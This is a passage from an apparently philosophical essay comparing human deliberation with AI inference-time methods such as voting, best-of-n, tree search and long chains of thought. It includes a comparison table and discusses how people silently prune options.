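| Person choosing dinner | Of dishes that came to mind | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | The person |
| Person guessing twice | Some, fading with time | Only if someone asks for it | The researcher averages | No | The researcher |
| Voting | None | None | No | No | The outer loop |
| Best-of-n | None | Only if the checker writes it | No | No | The outer loop |
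| Tree search | Scores only | Sometimes, when the network rates a step | No | No | The outer loop |
| OpenDeepThink | Through criticism of the previous version | Yes | Not across solutions | No | The outer loop, after fixed rounds |
| One long chain of thought | Yes, in the text | Often | Yes | Possibly | Usually the network |

The entry for memory matters beyond the current task. Chuma and colleagues argue that people can learn a problem-solving method only from a record that shows the alternatives rejected at each step. They give no experimental evidence, but the example of the notice makes this plausible. A trainee who saw only the third version would learn to mention the community centre, but if she saw all three with the librarian's reasons, she could learn to ask who visits on a Monday.

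The last column separates people from outer loops less clearly than it seems. A writer often stops because of a deadline, and an outer loop can respond to how the work is going. Vul and colleagues analysed agents that stop sampling once one option is far enough ahead, and found that the best such rules also use very few samples. DeepConf stops generating attempts for a similar reason. But a writer, like Shepherd's deliberator, can also stop because she has decided that the text is good enough for its purpose, whereas a rule about the margin between two answers doesn't assess whether either is good enough.

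### What people discard without noticing

A defender of outer loops can object that the first row of the table describes a writer's best case, because people reject most options without noticing. The librarian remembers the sentence about the roof because she wrote it down, but she can't list the openings she rejected before writing. Morris and colleagues' participants reported between two and four dishes on average, out of the thousands that a person could cook. Some process had already excluded the rest, and in the experiment with months it still used points that the participants knew were irrelevant.

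Pruning is similar. Roiser's *Bonsai trees in your brain* describes people as avoiding even considering whole branches that begin with a large loss, without weighing the gains that come later. People kept pruning even when it lost them points, so by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test the habit looks more like an association than an inference. If a person who prunes this way can still be deliberating when she plans, an outer loop's crude pruning doesn't show that the whole system isn't deliberating.

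The methods of these studies make human thinking look more deliberate than it is. Players and writers who think aloud can report only what they notice. Morris and colleagues asked people to recall their options afterwards, and acknowledge that people may remember a decision imperfectly. A full record of a writer's thinking might show that they reject far more ideas silently than they criticize with reasons. The outer loop, by contrast, can log everything it discards.

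The objection refutes the claim that real deliberation contains no blind selection, but it gives less support to counting a plain vote as deliberation. In the dinner study, an automatic process narrowed the options to a few dishes, and people then compared those dishes by how well they suited someone who had just had dental surgery. A plain vote has no step like that comparison. Best-of-n has one if its checker assesses the reasoning, and tree search has one if the network rates a position by what could follow from it.
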